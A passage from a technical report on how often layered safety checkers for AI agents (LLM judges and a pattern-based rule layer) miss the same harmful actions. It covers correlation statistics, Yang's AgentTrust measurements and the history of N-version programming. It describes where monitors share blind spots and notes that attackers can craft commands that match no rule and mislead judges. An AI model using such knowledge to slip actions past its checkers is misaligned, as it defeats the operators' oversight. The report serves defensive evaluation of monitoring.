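The floor is 1.00 for the two judges and 1.06 for the rule layer and the judge. Yang also tested a weak blocklist of 50 patterns, which missed 480 of the 560 actions. When it is paired with a judge that misses 59, the floor is 1.87 and phi cannot exceed 0.14. This pair could therefore score 1.87 layers, which looks close to independence, even if the blocklist caught nothing that the judge missed.

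Yang's remedy is to report where the result lies between the floor and full independence:

(layers − floor) ÷ (number of checkers − floor)

This score is 0 when the misses overlap as much as possible and 1 when they are independent. The two judges score 0.32, and the rule layer and the judge score 1.06. With the blocklist, the floor is so close to 2 that the result is hard to interpret.

Comparing two pairs by phi alone can therefore give the wrong order. In this invented example, each pair judges 1,000 harmful actions:

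| | Pair X | Pair Y |
|---|---|---|
| Misses by the originator | 100 | 20 |
| Misses by the corroborator | 100 | 200 |
| Joint misses | 50 | 20 |
| Originator's misses that the corroborator catches | 50% | 0% |
| Phi | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Largest possible phi | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Odds ratio | 17 | Infinite |
| Multiplication-equivalent layers | 1.30 | 1.42 |
| Floor | 1.00 | 1.42 |

Pair Y's corroborator misses every action that its originator misses, so it adds nothing, while pair X's corroborator stops half of the actions that its originator misses. Yet Y looks less dependent when measured by phi, and it also looks better on the raw number of layers. The mistake is visible only when phi is compared with its largest possible value, or the number of layers with its smallest possible value.

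Y still has fewer joint misses than X, 20 against 50, because its originator is much better. Correlation measures how the misses overlap, not how many there are, so an operator who wants the least harm should choose the arrangement with the lowest joint miss rate. The operator could also remove Y's corroborator and be no worse off.

Bhardwaj and colleagues encountered this problem in real data when they ran pairs of agents on 6,000 tasks each and recorded which agents failed. In one pair, the agents failed at quite different rates, 39% and 51%, and phi was 0.75. In another, both agents failed on about 37% to 38% of tasks, and phi was 0.82. Phi suggests that failures were more closely linked in the second pair, but the odds ratios were in the opposite order, about 131 for the first pair and 107 for the second, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

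The odds ratio avoids this problem because multiplying all the counts in a row or column by the same number doesn't change it. Evaluators can therefore still use it when they deliberately add more of the actions that an originator tends to miss, whereas phi would change with the mix. But the odds ratio doesn't give a rate, so an odds ratio of 15 is compatible with a joint miss rate of 5% or 0.05%, depending on how often each checker misses.

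The *overlap* is the number of joint misses divided by the number of actions that at least one checker missed. It has the same weakness as phi. It is 33% for pair X but only 10% for pair Y, because Y's corroborator makes many other mistakes. Bhardwaj and colleagues still report it alongside the odds ratio because it measures how much of the observed failure a redundant agent leaves uncaught.

### Why raw agreement misleads

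How often two checkers agree is a poor measure of how often they fail together, because most of the agreement consists of actions that both catch. The two judges agree on 500 of the 560 harmful actions (89%), and the rule layer and the judge agree on 440 (79%). These figures look similar, although one pair has four times as many joint misses as the other.

Accurate models inevitably agree often, whether or not they make the same mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) give the example of two independent models that are each 90% accurate. Both are right on 81% of the questions by chance alone.

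One solution is to look only at the questions that both models get wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to those questions. On the HELM benchmark, where each question has three wrong options, models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time, but pairs drawn from 71 models agreed 60% of the time on average. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, random choice among the wrong options would produce 12.7% agreement, but pairs drawn from 349 models averaged 42.3%.

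This measure can't be used on approve-or-refuse verdicts. If two judges are both wrong about a harmful action, both have approved it, so they always agree. The measure becomes useful when a corroborator works out its own answer and compares it with the originator's, for instance by reading the account number from the invoice again. It then approves a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake:

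corroborator's miss rate = P(corroborator errs, given that the originator erred) × P(same wrong answer, given that both erred)

Suppose the corroborator misreads half of the invoices that the originator misread. If 60% of those misreadings match the originator's, the corroborator approves 30% of the originator's errors. The other 40% produce a disagreement, which stops the payment even though neither has the right number.

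Kim and colleagues found the same mechanism in LLM judges that rely on their own answers. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given that answer itself, and it marks a correct answer as wrong when its own answer is wrong. As a result, it overrates models less accurate than itself and underrates more accurate ones. The team therefore recommends calibrating each combination of model and judge against known answers.

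Agreement above the random rate doesn't show why two models agree. Some wrong options may be more tempting than others, as when an invoice shows an old account number in large type and the new one in a footnote.

Goel and colleagues instead compare all the answers and subtract the agreement expected from the two models' accuracy. Their measure, *Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement* (CAPA), extends an older one called *error consistency*. Both have the form

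similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracy would, and a positive value means that they agree more often. Error consistency counts two models as agreeing if both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. CAPA counts them as agreeing only if they give the same answer. For questions with k options, its chance agreement is

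(accuracy of model 1 × accuracy of model 2) + (error rate of model 1 × error rate of model 2) ÷ (k − 1)

The final division reflects the assumption that an independent model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. If the number of options varies, Goel and colleagues average 1 ÷ (k − 1) over the questions.

Suppose two models are each 70% accurate on questions with four options. Chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.09 ÷ 3 = 0.52. If both are right on 60% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on another 12%, their observed agreement is 0.72 and CAPA is 0.20 ÷ 0.48 = 0.42. If both were still wrong on 20% of the questions but their wrong answers never matched, CAPA would fall to 0.17, while error consistency would stay at 0.52.

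The full version of CAPA also uses the probability each model assigns to every option. It computes observed agreement as the chance that the models would match if each drew its answer from its own probabilities, and it replaces accuracy with the average probability assigned to the correct option. Unlike comparing only the chosen answers, this distinguishes a model that is 99% sure of an answer from one that barely prefers it.

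For approve-or-refuse verdicts without probabilities, CAPA reduces to error consistency. It gives 0.43 for the two judges and −0.02 for the rule layer and the judge, the same as phi to two decimal places, so it adds almost nothing to their tables. CAPA is more useful before a corroborator is built, because an evaluator can calculate it from models' answers to an existing benchmark and look for candidates that make different mistakes from the originator. The evaluator still has to test the candidates on harmful actions to see whether those differences carry over.

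## Measuring joint misses on labelled agent actions

The counts for the two judges and the rule layer come from a larger measurement by Yang, who ran one rule layer and four LLM judges on 1,119 labelled agent actions. Of these, 560 are labelled "block", 379 "allow" and 180 "warn". Yang counts misses on the block cases and false alarms on the allow cases, and leaves out the warn cases. Most of the actions are ones a coding or operations agent might propose, such as shell commands, database queries and changes to cloud services.

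### Who wrote and labelled the cases

The rule layer and all three corpora come from AgentTrust, Yang's open-source program for checking agents' actions before they run. Yang has a stake in how well the rules perform, so the origin of each corpus matters.

In *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) describes drafting the first corpus's 300 cases from incident reports, security checklists and catalogues of attack techniques. Each case is meant to resemble another with a different label. For example, deleting a project's downloaded packages is harmless, but a similar command that deletes the whole disk is not. Yang labelled the cases using a written rubric based on whether the action can be undone, whether it affects anything beyond the project's own files and whether it involves passwords or keys. Yang also developed the rules on these cases, so the cases are not a fair test of the rule layer.

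The project team froze a version of the rules before writing the second corpus of 630 cases. When a case exposed a missing rule, the team added the rule and kept the case. This could have biased the results, but when Yang tested the frozen rules, the joint results on this corpus differed by only one harmful action.

The third, external corpus has 189 cases about cloud permissions, databases, software packages and other areas that the default rules don't target. A language model wrote 224 candidates and labelled them against a rubric. Someone who had not written any of the AgentTrust reports then labelled them all again without seeing the first labels, and agreed on 193. Yang discarded the other 31, plus a few that gave away their answers or overlapped with earlier material. The remaining labels are more trustworthy than those in the other two corpora, but the cases are clearer than average.

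### What the checkers saw

The rule layer has 174 text patterns. The judges are GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, although an older Opus model answered some of the calls. Each judge received the type of action, the tool, the exact content and the parameters. It rated five kinds of risk, such as data exposure and reversibility, and then chose a verdict of allow, warn, block or review.

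No judge saw a user's request, a conversation or an agent's explanation. Shared context therefore can't explain why two judges miss the same action, unlike in the experiments on self-review. For the same reason, the study didn't test whether judges can tell if a user authorised an action, which is where the permission checkers in Claude Code and Codex failed most.

A "warn" verdict lets the action run with a notice, so it counts as a miss on a block case. A "review" verdict holds the action for a person, and Yang scores it two ways. *Primary* scoring counts it as a catch, as in the previous section's tables. *Strict* scoring counts it as a miss, because the checker itself didn't stop the action.

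| Checker | Misses, primary | Misses, strict |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 75 (13.4%) | 78 (13.9%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 (1.4%) | 55 (9.8%) |
| Claude Opus | 59 (10.5%) | 61 (10.9%) |
| Claude Haiku | 59 (10.5%) | 76 (13.6%) |
| Claude Sonnet | 95 (17.0%) | 107 (19.1%) |

GPT-5.5 does far better than the other judges under primary scoring because it asked for review on 47 harmful actions, but it does about as well as they do under strict scoring.

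### Joint misses for each pair

The next table uses strict scoring to compare the joint misses Yang observed with those predicted by multiplying the checkers' individual miss rates. The last two columns give multiplication-equivalent layers, a measure on which two independent checkers would score 2.

| Pair | Predicted joint misses | Observed joint misses | Layers, strict | Layers, primary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
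| Rule layer and GPT-5.5 | 7.7 | 10 | 1.88 | 1.80 |
| Rule layer and Haiku | 10.6 | 14 | 1.86 | 1.94 |
| Rule layer and Opus | 8.5 | 7 | 2.09 | 2.06 |
| Rule layer and Sonnet | 14.9 | 14 | 2.03 | 2.13 |
| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 7.5 | 31 | 1.34 | 1.40 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 6.0 | 27 | 1.34 | 1.40 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 10.5 | 32 | 1.44 | 1.57 |
| Haiku and Opus | 8.3 | 35 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 14.5 | 52 | 1.30 | 1.28 |
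| Opus and Sonnet | 11.7 | 53 | 1.22 | 1.21 |

Any two judges amount to about 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers under strict scoring, and the rule layer with one judge amounts to 1.86 to 2.09. The lowest possible scores for these pairs are all between 1.01 and 1.17, so unequal miss rates don't explain the gap. Every pair of judges has three to five times as many joint misses as multiplying their miss rates predicts. The correlations are statistically significant for all six pairs of judges but for none of the four pairs that include the rule layer.

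The rule layer caught between 82% and 89% of each judge's misses. A second judge caught between 13% and 70%, depending on the pair. In the worst case, Sonnet caught only 8 of the 61 actions that Opus missed.

The evidence that the rule layer fails independently of the judges is weaker than the evidence that the judges tend to fail together. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the cases, don't overlap between the two groups of pairs under strict scoring, but they overlap somewhat under primary scoring. They also overlap within any single corpus. Yang ran a test designed to establish that the rule layer and the judges fail independently, but it didn't establish this.

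Pooling the corpora also hides some of the overlap between the rule layer's misses and the judges' within each corpus, because the rule layer misses most often on the external corpus, where most of the judges miss least often. When Yang compared actions only with others from the same corpus, the odds ratios for the rule layer and each judge rose from 0.7–2.2 to 1.7–4.0. All of the new ratios are above 1, but none is significantly different from it.

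### The rule layer outside its own territory

The rule layer missed about 6% of harmful actions on the first two corpora and 46 of 87 (52.9%) on the external corpus. It also raised false alarms on 22.4% of the harmless cases in the external corpus.

Yang's published scores are detailed enough to recover how the checkers overlapped on this corpus. The next table uses strict scoring, counts each judge's misses separately and, in the last row, averages over every possible second judge:

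| | All 560 harmful actions | The 87 external ones |
|---|---|---|
| Misses by the four judges | 299 | 29 |
| Share that the rule layer catches | 85% | 31% |
| Share that a second judge catches | 49% | 66% |

Whether to pair a judge with rules therefore depends on whether the rules cover the actions in question. Where they did, the rule layer was a much better second checker than another judge. On unfamiliar actions, it caught less than half as many of the judges' misses as a second judge did, although this is based on only 29 misses. Yang's own comparison shows a similar pattern. On the 630-case corpus, a rule layer with a judge beat a pair of judges in all 12 comparisons under strict scoring, but on the external corpus it did better in only one of 12.

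In a second report, *AgentTrust* (June 2026), Yang's explanation is that many harmful actions look the same as harmless ones. An agent may send usage statistics to a company's approved storage service, and an attacker may use the same command and service to smuggle out passwords. A pattern broad enough to catch the theft would also block the legitimate upload. In the extreme case, the same command, character for character, can read a password to fix a fault or to steal it. Yang presents this as work for a judge, but a judge that sees only the command can't tell those two uses apart either, so it also needs to see what the user asked for.

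Classifiers can show this kind of drop too. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe content, missed 15% of one set of policy violations and 46% of the prompt injections in the AgentDojo benchmark, with nearly the same false-alarm rate. A miss rate quoted without its corpus is therefore little help in predicting how the same checker will do elsewhere.

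### Better rules that caught nothing new

A team might strengthen its stack by improving its weakest checker. Yang tried this by writing an extra pack of rules for cloud services, using separate cases to develop it. The pack cut the rule layer's overall miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% under strict scoring. On the external corpus, the miss rate fell from 52.9% to 33.3% under primary scoring.

To see what this added, Yang took each of the four possible teams of three judges and listed the harmful actions that the whole team missed. Under strict scoring the four lists contain 98 entries, with some actions appearing on more than one list. Yang then counted how many entries a further checker would catch:

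| Checker added to three judges | Its own miss rate, strict | New catches, strict | New catches, primary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 | 31 |
| Rule layer with the cloud pack | 11.1% | 86 | 31 |
| A fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 | 21 |
| Blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 | 2 |

The cloud pack caught no harmful actions that the rest of the stack had missed. On the external corpus, it stopped 15 more harmful actions under strict scoring, but all four judges had already caught every one. The fourth judge had about the same miss rate as the original rule layer but made only a quarter as many new catches. Even the blocklist caught a few harmful actions that three judges had let through.

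The pack also made the rule layer look less independent. With Opus on the external corpus, the score fell from 2.05 layers to 1.88, although the number of joint misses stayed the same and only the rule layer's own miss rate changed. A team deciding whether an improvement is worth having should therefore count the joint misses before and after.

This result covers only one pack, and nearly all of the pack's effect was on one corpus, so it doesn't show that better rules never help. Yang wrote the pack for a subject area. Rules written from a list of the judges' own misses might do better, but nobody has tested that here.

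### Other models and another team's cases

Three of the four judges are Anthropic models, and Yang has no record of which version of GPT-5.5 answered. Yang therefore added a judge from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, for the second and third corpora. This judge received one case per request, and the log lists the same model for all 1,638 requests.

Under strict scoring, the DeepSeek judge scored 1.26 to 1.34 layers when paired with each of the other judges and 1.83 when paired with the rule layer. Its lowest score was with GPT-5.5, which is from another company and whose verdicts Yang had collected separately. In this study, pairing models from different vendors gave no clear gain over pairing two from the same vendor.

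Yang also reran the three Claude judges with fixed versions. The overlap barely changed, with pairs of judges scoring 1.20 to 1.37 layers and the rule layer paired with a judge scoring 1.88 to 2.18. But the individual error rates changed a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised false alarms on 76 of the 379 harmless cases, compared with 6 in an earlier run that Yang had recorded as the same version. It missed 21 harmful actions, while Sonnet 5 missed 95. A judge's published miss rate may therefore not hold after a change of version or test set-up, even if its tendency to fail alongside other judges does.

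The result is weaker on cases from outside the project. *RedCode* (2024) is a benchmark of risky code. Its creators wrote some Python snippets by hand, expanded the set with AI help and had language models translate it into shell commands. Yang used 598 of the shell scripts, all labelled harmful, and compared the checkers on the 558 that all three Claude judges answered. Under strict scoring, the rule layer missed 431 (77%) and the judges each missed between 336 and 407 (60% to 73%). Yang again counted "warn" as a miss, which may make the checkers look worse than they are.

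On the scale where 0 means the greatest possible overlap and 1 means independence, the rule layer paired with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, and two judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. The rule layer and judge were again closer to independence than two judges, but well below the 0.86 or more they scored on Yang's own corpora. Some of the scripts are probably hard for every kind of checker. At these miss rates, even two independent checkers would let about half of the scripts through.

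A related test found a similar overlap among models. *Taxi* (2026) examined four agents from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, each of which had judged whether 2,737 software warnings pointed to real faults. All four were wrong on 574 warnings, compared with about 120 expected if their errors were independent. However, *Taxi* suggests that the benchmark's labels may be wrong for some of the 574. A wrong label counts every correct answer as an error, so accurate checkers appear to share a weakness.

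Wrong labels could also distort Yang's comparison. If an action in the first corpus is harmless but labelled "block", good judges will all "miss" it, while rules developed against that label will catch it. The rule layer would then look more independent of the judges than it is. Wrong labels can't be the whole explanation, because the judges' misses also overlap on the external corpus, where a second person confirmed the labels.

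### A procedure for testing a pair of checkers

Yang withdrew seven conclusions during the analysis and describes what went wrong. Together with two lessons from other work, those mistakes suggest the following order of work:

1. **Keep tuning cases apart.** Leave out of the final count any case that somebody used to write a rule or adjust a prompt. On the 129 harmful actions in Yang's first corpus, the rule layer and a judge never missed the same one, but Yang had developed the rules on those cases. Report each corpus separately as well as the total.

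2. **Get a second set of labels.** The second person should not see the first labels or the checkers' verdicts. Disputed cases are better kept as a separate group than thrown away, since a corroborator will meet unclear cases in use.

3. **Remove text that reveals the label.** Each of Yang's cases has a short description written by its author, and 126 of the 560 descriptions of harmful actions contain a word that names the threat. When the DeepSeek judge could read the descriptions, its misses on the external corpus fell from 7 to 0 under strict scoring. Yang hid them from the judges in the main results. Check the rest of the input too: Yang found that the test software had been adding a list of project notes to the judges' instructions, and ran the main collection again without it.

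4. **Present cases as the checker will meet them.** Yang sent the Claude judges ten cases at a time. When they judged about 100 of the cases again one by one, 10% to 16% of their verdicts changed. A deployed corroborator normally sees one action at a time, so the test should do the same, or at least measure the difference on a sample.

5. **Log which model answers each call.** Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but Opus 4.8 completed 50 of the 112 batches, and in 36 of those only the log of the served model showed it. The older model judged 79% of the harmful actions in the external corpus but 32% of those in the first. Yang had planned to keep only the version that answered most often, which would have left 279 of the 560 harmful actions, so that plan had to go.

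6. **Run each checker twice.** The agreement between two runs of one judge shows how much of the variation is noise. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, used a similar baseline when they tested safeguards against *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to produce harmful text. Two runs of the same attack on an unprotected model had a phi of 0.62, and they couldn't distinguish any of 21 pairs of safeguards from that level. Without the baseline, many of the pairs would have seemed to share a weakness.

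7. **Decide what an escalation is worth.** Switching between primary and strict scoring reversed five of Yang's conclusions, each time because primary scoring favoured the judge that escalated most. For example, GPT-5.5 appeared to catch 21 actions that the three Claude judges had missed, but 8 of those were requests for review. If nobody handles such requests, they stop nothing. If somebody does, that person's miss rate belongs in the calculation. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and reviewers no better than that would let about 41 of GPT-5.5's 47 escalated actions run. Its miss rate would then be 8.7% instead of 1.4%. Real reviewers may look harder at an action that a judge has flagged.

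8. **Publish the four counts for each pair.** With the number of actions that both checkers missed, that each missed alone and that both caught, a reader can work out any of the statistics. Do the same for false alarms. On the second and third corpora, the rule layer raised 17 false alarms on 246 harmless actions, and each of the four main judges shared at most one of them. Nearly all of the rule layer's false alarms are therefore extra work.

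### Attackers and the originator's own errors

Even a careful version of this test covers a fixed set of cases, and nobody in Yang's study was trying to get past the checkers. An attacker who knows the rules can write a command that matches none of them and includes text meant to mislead a judge. Yang warns operators not to treat a score near 2 as protection against someone looking for actions that both checkers miss.

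Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments show how much a safeguard's miss rate can depend on the attacker's method. One safeguard let through 3% of attempts under one method and 19% under another, although the second method had only a thirtieth of the search budget. When they attacked several safeguards working together, more attacks succeeded than they had predicted from testing each safeguard alone, wherever there was enough data to compare. The combined safeguards also refused 83% of harmless requests, against a prediction of 60%. An operator who expects attackers should therefore test the safeguards together.

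The main results for the rule layer rest on only 7 to 14 joint misses per pair under strict scoring, so a few different verdicts would change them noticeably. All the judges also used the same basic prompt, and the only rules Yang tested were text patterns. Typed permissions, or a small classifier trained for the purpose, might overlap with the judges more or less than these rules do.

People and language models wrote the actions in Yang's cases for the test, so the cases also include no mistakes by an originator. The overlap between two judges is therefore only a proxy for the overlap between an agent and its corroborator. An operator who has collected the agent's own harmful proposals, including near misses that a person stopped, can run the same procedure on them.

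## Hard cases and shared flaws as causes of correlation

Yang's judges saw only the proposed actions, yet every pair had at least three times as many joint misses as multiplying their individual miss rates would predict. Some harmful actions may be hard for any checker to recognise, or the judges may share a flaw, such as a habit learned from similar training data.

Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s with *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately, every version is run, and the majority answer is used. Its supporters hoped that the teams would make different mistakes. Because of its cost, it was mostly limited to safety-critical systems, but The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again because language models make programs cheap to write.

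### Why a lack of contact does not produce independence

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that programs can fail together even if the people who wrote them never communicate. The argument applies equally to checkers.

Imagine a population of checkers that somebody might have built for a job. The *difficulty* of a case, θ, is the share of that population that errs on it. Now draw two checkers at random. On any one case, the first errs with probability θ and so does the second, and neither draw affects the other, so both err with probability θ². Averaging over all the harmful actions an operator faces gives the joint miss rate:

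P(both miss) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Here E means the average over cases. The last step holds because variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. Since E[θ] is the average miss rate, E[θ]² is the independence product. Variance is zero if every case is equally hard and positive otherwise, so any variation in difficulty raises the joint miss rate above the independence product.

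Suppose that checkers miss 2% of the time on 90% of harmful actions and 80% of the time on the other 10%. Out of 1,000 harmful actions, two such checkers would on average produce these counts:

| | Easy actions | Hard actions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Miss rate of each checker | 2% | 80% | 9.8% |
| Misses by the first checker | 18 | 80 | 98 |
| Misses by both | 0.4 | 64 | 64.4 |

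Multiplying the overall miss rates predicts 9.6 joint misses (0.098 × 0.098 = 0.96%). The true rate is 6.4%, and the variance of θ, 5.5%, accounts for the whole difference. The two checkers miss independently within each column, but hard actions, only a tenth of the total, make up 80 of the 98 that the first checker misses. The second checker therefore misses 66% of those 98. Phi is 0.62, and the pair is worth 1.18 multiplication-equivalent layers, slightly less than Yang's most closely linked pair of judges.

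Failures can be strongly correlated even when each hard input causes only a small share of programs to fail. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented examples, 99% of inputs cause no failures in any program, and no input causes more than 10% of the programs to fail. The average program fails on 0.02% of inputs. By the formula, two programs would fail together about 145 times as often as if their failures were independent, because all the failures occur on the same 1% of inputs.

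Correlation is also a poor measure of how hard the cases are. If an evaluator tested the two checkers on the hard tenth alone, θ would be 80% for every action, phi would be zero and the independence product would be exactly right, but 64% of the actions would get past both checkers. Eckhardt and Lee warn against inferring independence from a low failure rate or dependence from a high one, since only the variance of θ matters.

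Their result is an average over all the pairs of checkers that could be drawn, so two particular checkers may happen to miss entirely different cases.

### A corroborator that finds different cases hard

The formula above assumes that both checkers come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let each come from a different development method, with its own difficulty for each case. The variance then becomes a covariance:

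P(both miss) = E[θ₁] × E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods, and zero if the difficulty of a case for one method is unrelated to its difficulty for the other. It is negative if each method tends to do well where the other does badly, and the joint miss rate is then below the independence product. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* reached a similar result for hardware whose chance of failure varies with its surroundings.

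To see how much this can matter, take an originator that misses actions at the rates in the table above, and give it four possible corroborators:

| Corroborator | Its own miss rate | Joint misses per 1,000 | Share of the originator's misses it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the same tenth hard | 9.8% | 64 | 34% |
| Finds a different tenth hard | 9.8% | 3.5 | 96% |
| Finds every action equally hard | 9.8% | 9.6 | 90% |
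| Finds every action equally hard, but is much weaker | 50% | 49 | 50% |

A corroborator that misses half of all harmful actions would stop more of this originator's errors than one that misses only a tenth but struggles with the same cases as the originator. The first corroborator might raise more false alarms, which the table doesn't include.

A buyer should therefore compare miss rates for each kind of action, and look for a corroborator that does well on the kinds the originator gets wrong. For the $40,000 invoice, a judge that reads the email will miss a careful forgery more often than a clumsy one. A program that compares the account number with the company's supplier record will catch both equally well, because the quality of the email doesn't affect the comparison. It would miss a fraudulent payment if somebody had already tampered with the record, but that has little to do with how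 convincing the email is.

Littlewood and Miller treat a method as a series of decisions and show that different decisions make different behaviour likely but do not guarantee it. They describe a joint failure rate lower than independence would give as theoretically possible. Yang's pooled figures contain a small example of covariances that partly cancel. The rule layer did worst on the external corpus, where most of the judges did best, and this hid some of the overlap in their failures. An operator whose agents take a different mix of actions might not get the same cancellation.

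### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of independence. Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, write the same program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students all worked from one specification, whose ambiguities had been removed during earlier use, and Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the project with one another.

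Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, since a common set might have removed faults that several programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a separate, heavily tested program. Any discrepancy counted as a failure.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their separate failure rates if failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. The test statistic was 100.51, against a threshold of 2.33 for rejecting independence at the 99% level.

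Pairs of programs differed widely in how often they failed together, as Eckhardt and Lee's averages allow. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them, though fewer than one shared failure would be expected if the two failed independently. Another Irvine program failed 260 times but never together with any Virginia program. The shared faults all involved programs from both universities, which are 3,000 miles apart, so contact between students is an unlikely explanation. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar.

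Programs that contain the same mistake may or may not fail on the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures per program, but more than one program failed on the same input only eight times. In another case, students checking whether three points lie on a line forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. One of their programs failed 231 times as a result, and another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed.

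Conversely, some programs failed together because of faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the code. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later examined the faults in the 27 programs and proposed a model of why different faults can make programs fail on the same inputs. By the same reasoning, two LLM judges could miss the same action for different reasons, or they could share a kind of mistake without missing the same actions.

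### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the study. They argued that its student programmers had worked casually on a small class project with too little testing, and that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. They also said that UCLA's own experiment with six programs had found very few identical faults.

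In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, a lower rate than any the UCLA group had published. They said the longer UCLA specification prescribed the algorithms, which left less room for the programs to differ. Their central objection was that counting identical faults doesn't test independence. Testing it requires running the programs on the same inputs and counting how often they fail together, and Knight and Leveson found no sign that the UCLA group had done so.

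This is one side's account of the argument, but it includes a replication that is stronger evidence than either side's view of the students. A NASA-led team that included John Kelly, one of the critics, collected the same type of data on 20 programs from four universities, developed by a process similar to UCLA's. The team also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Knight and Leveson rejected independence for one small problem, said that the result might not extend to others, and did not claim that N-version programming fails to improve reliability. Researchers argued for years about how much it helps. In 2005 Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, still called fault correlation a debatable topic, and Lyu had been one of the original critics. There was less disagreement about independence itself. Littlewood,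 Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, conclude that the assumption of independence is untenable, so engineers have to assess how dependent the versions are, which is hard.

### How much of the judges' correlation is difficulty

Yang tried to work out how much of the overlap between LLM judges' misses comes from hard cases. The excess overlap is the number of joint misses beyond what we would expect if the judges missed cases independently. The two judges with 29 joint misses were expected to have about 6, so their excess is about 23.

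Nobody can observe difficulty directly, so Yang estimated it from the other checkers. For each pair of judges, an action's difficulty score is the fraction of the remaining checkers that missed it. Yang then compared actions with similar scores to see how much of the excess difficulty accounts for. The answer depended heavily on which checkers produced the score:

| Checkers used to score difficulty | Share of excess, primary scoring | Share of excess, strict scoring |
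|---|---|---|
| The other two judges | 53.9% | 61.8% |
| The other two judges and the rule layer | 31.8% | 48.1% |

Adding the rule layer lowered the share because its misses are a poor predictor of which actions judges find hard. An earlier draft of the paper treated one such estimate, about 47%, as a lower bound, but Yang withdrew that claim.

The invented example with easy and hard actions shows how far off such an estimate can be. Difficulty is the only cause of the excess that I built into the example, so the correct estimate is 100%.

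An evaluator who scored difficulty by the verdict of one more judge from the same population would get an estimate of 62%. Using two more judges would raise the estimate to 77%, and adding a rule layer that misses 13% of both easy and hard actions would lower it to 65%. A few verdicts measure difficulty only noisily, so part of its effect is not accounted for and looks like a shared flaw.

The estimate can also be too high. If all the judges share a blind spot, the ones that supply the score will also miss the affected actions. Those actions then look difficult, and the calculation counts the shared flaw as difficulty.

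Yang also looked for a shared weakness in catching commands that an attacker has encoded or otherwise disguised. Among actions of similar difficulty, two judges both missed disguised commands less often than other commands, the opposite of what a shared weakness would produce. For the narrower definition of disguise, though, this result rests on at most three joint misses per pair. On the RedCode scripts, difficulty accounted for 58% to 69% of the excess between two judges and 76% to 91% of the excess between the rule layer and a judge, under primary scoring. Much of the overlap there seems to come from scripts that are hard for both checkers.

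Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, reports a much smaller figure for a panel of LLM judges. The panel's majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% predicted for independent votes, and Kohli attributes only 6.8% of that gap to difficulty. The two studies measure different things:

| | Yang | Kohli |
|---|---|---|
| What difficulty has to explain | Excess joint misses by two judges | Accuracy lost by a majority vote of nine |
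| How the study measures difficulty | Misses by other checkers | Disagreement among 100 people |
| Task | Recognising harmful actions | Deciding whether one sentence follows from another |
| Share explained | 31.8% to 61.8% | 6.8% |

How each method measures difficulty probably matters most. If people agree on a question but most models get it wrong, Kohli's method treats it as easy and leaves the models' shared error unexplained, while Yang's would treat it as hard. Kohli's figure also rises to 13.5% when questions are sorted into ten levels of difficulty instead of three.

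Like Yang, Kohli also measured correlation between pairs. Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions of similar difficulty, which preserves the effect of difficulty but breaks any other link between judges. The average phi fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty as people experience it accounts for about 15% of the correlation. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that evaluators should estimate how much association difficulty alone would produce before attributing it to a shared mechanism. Difficulty accounted for 71% of the association for one of their target models and about half that share for another.

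### Why verdicts alone cannot separate the causes

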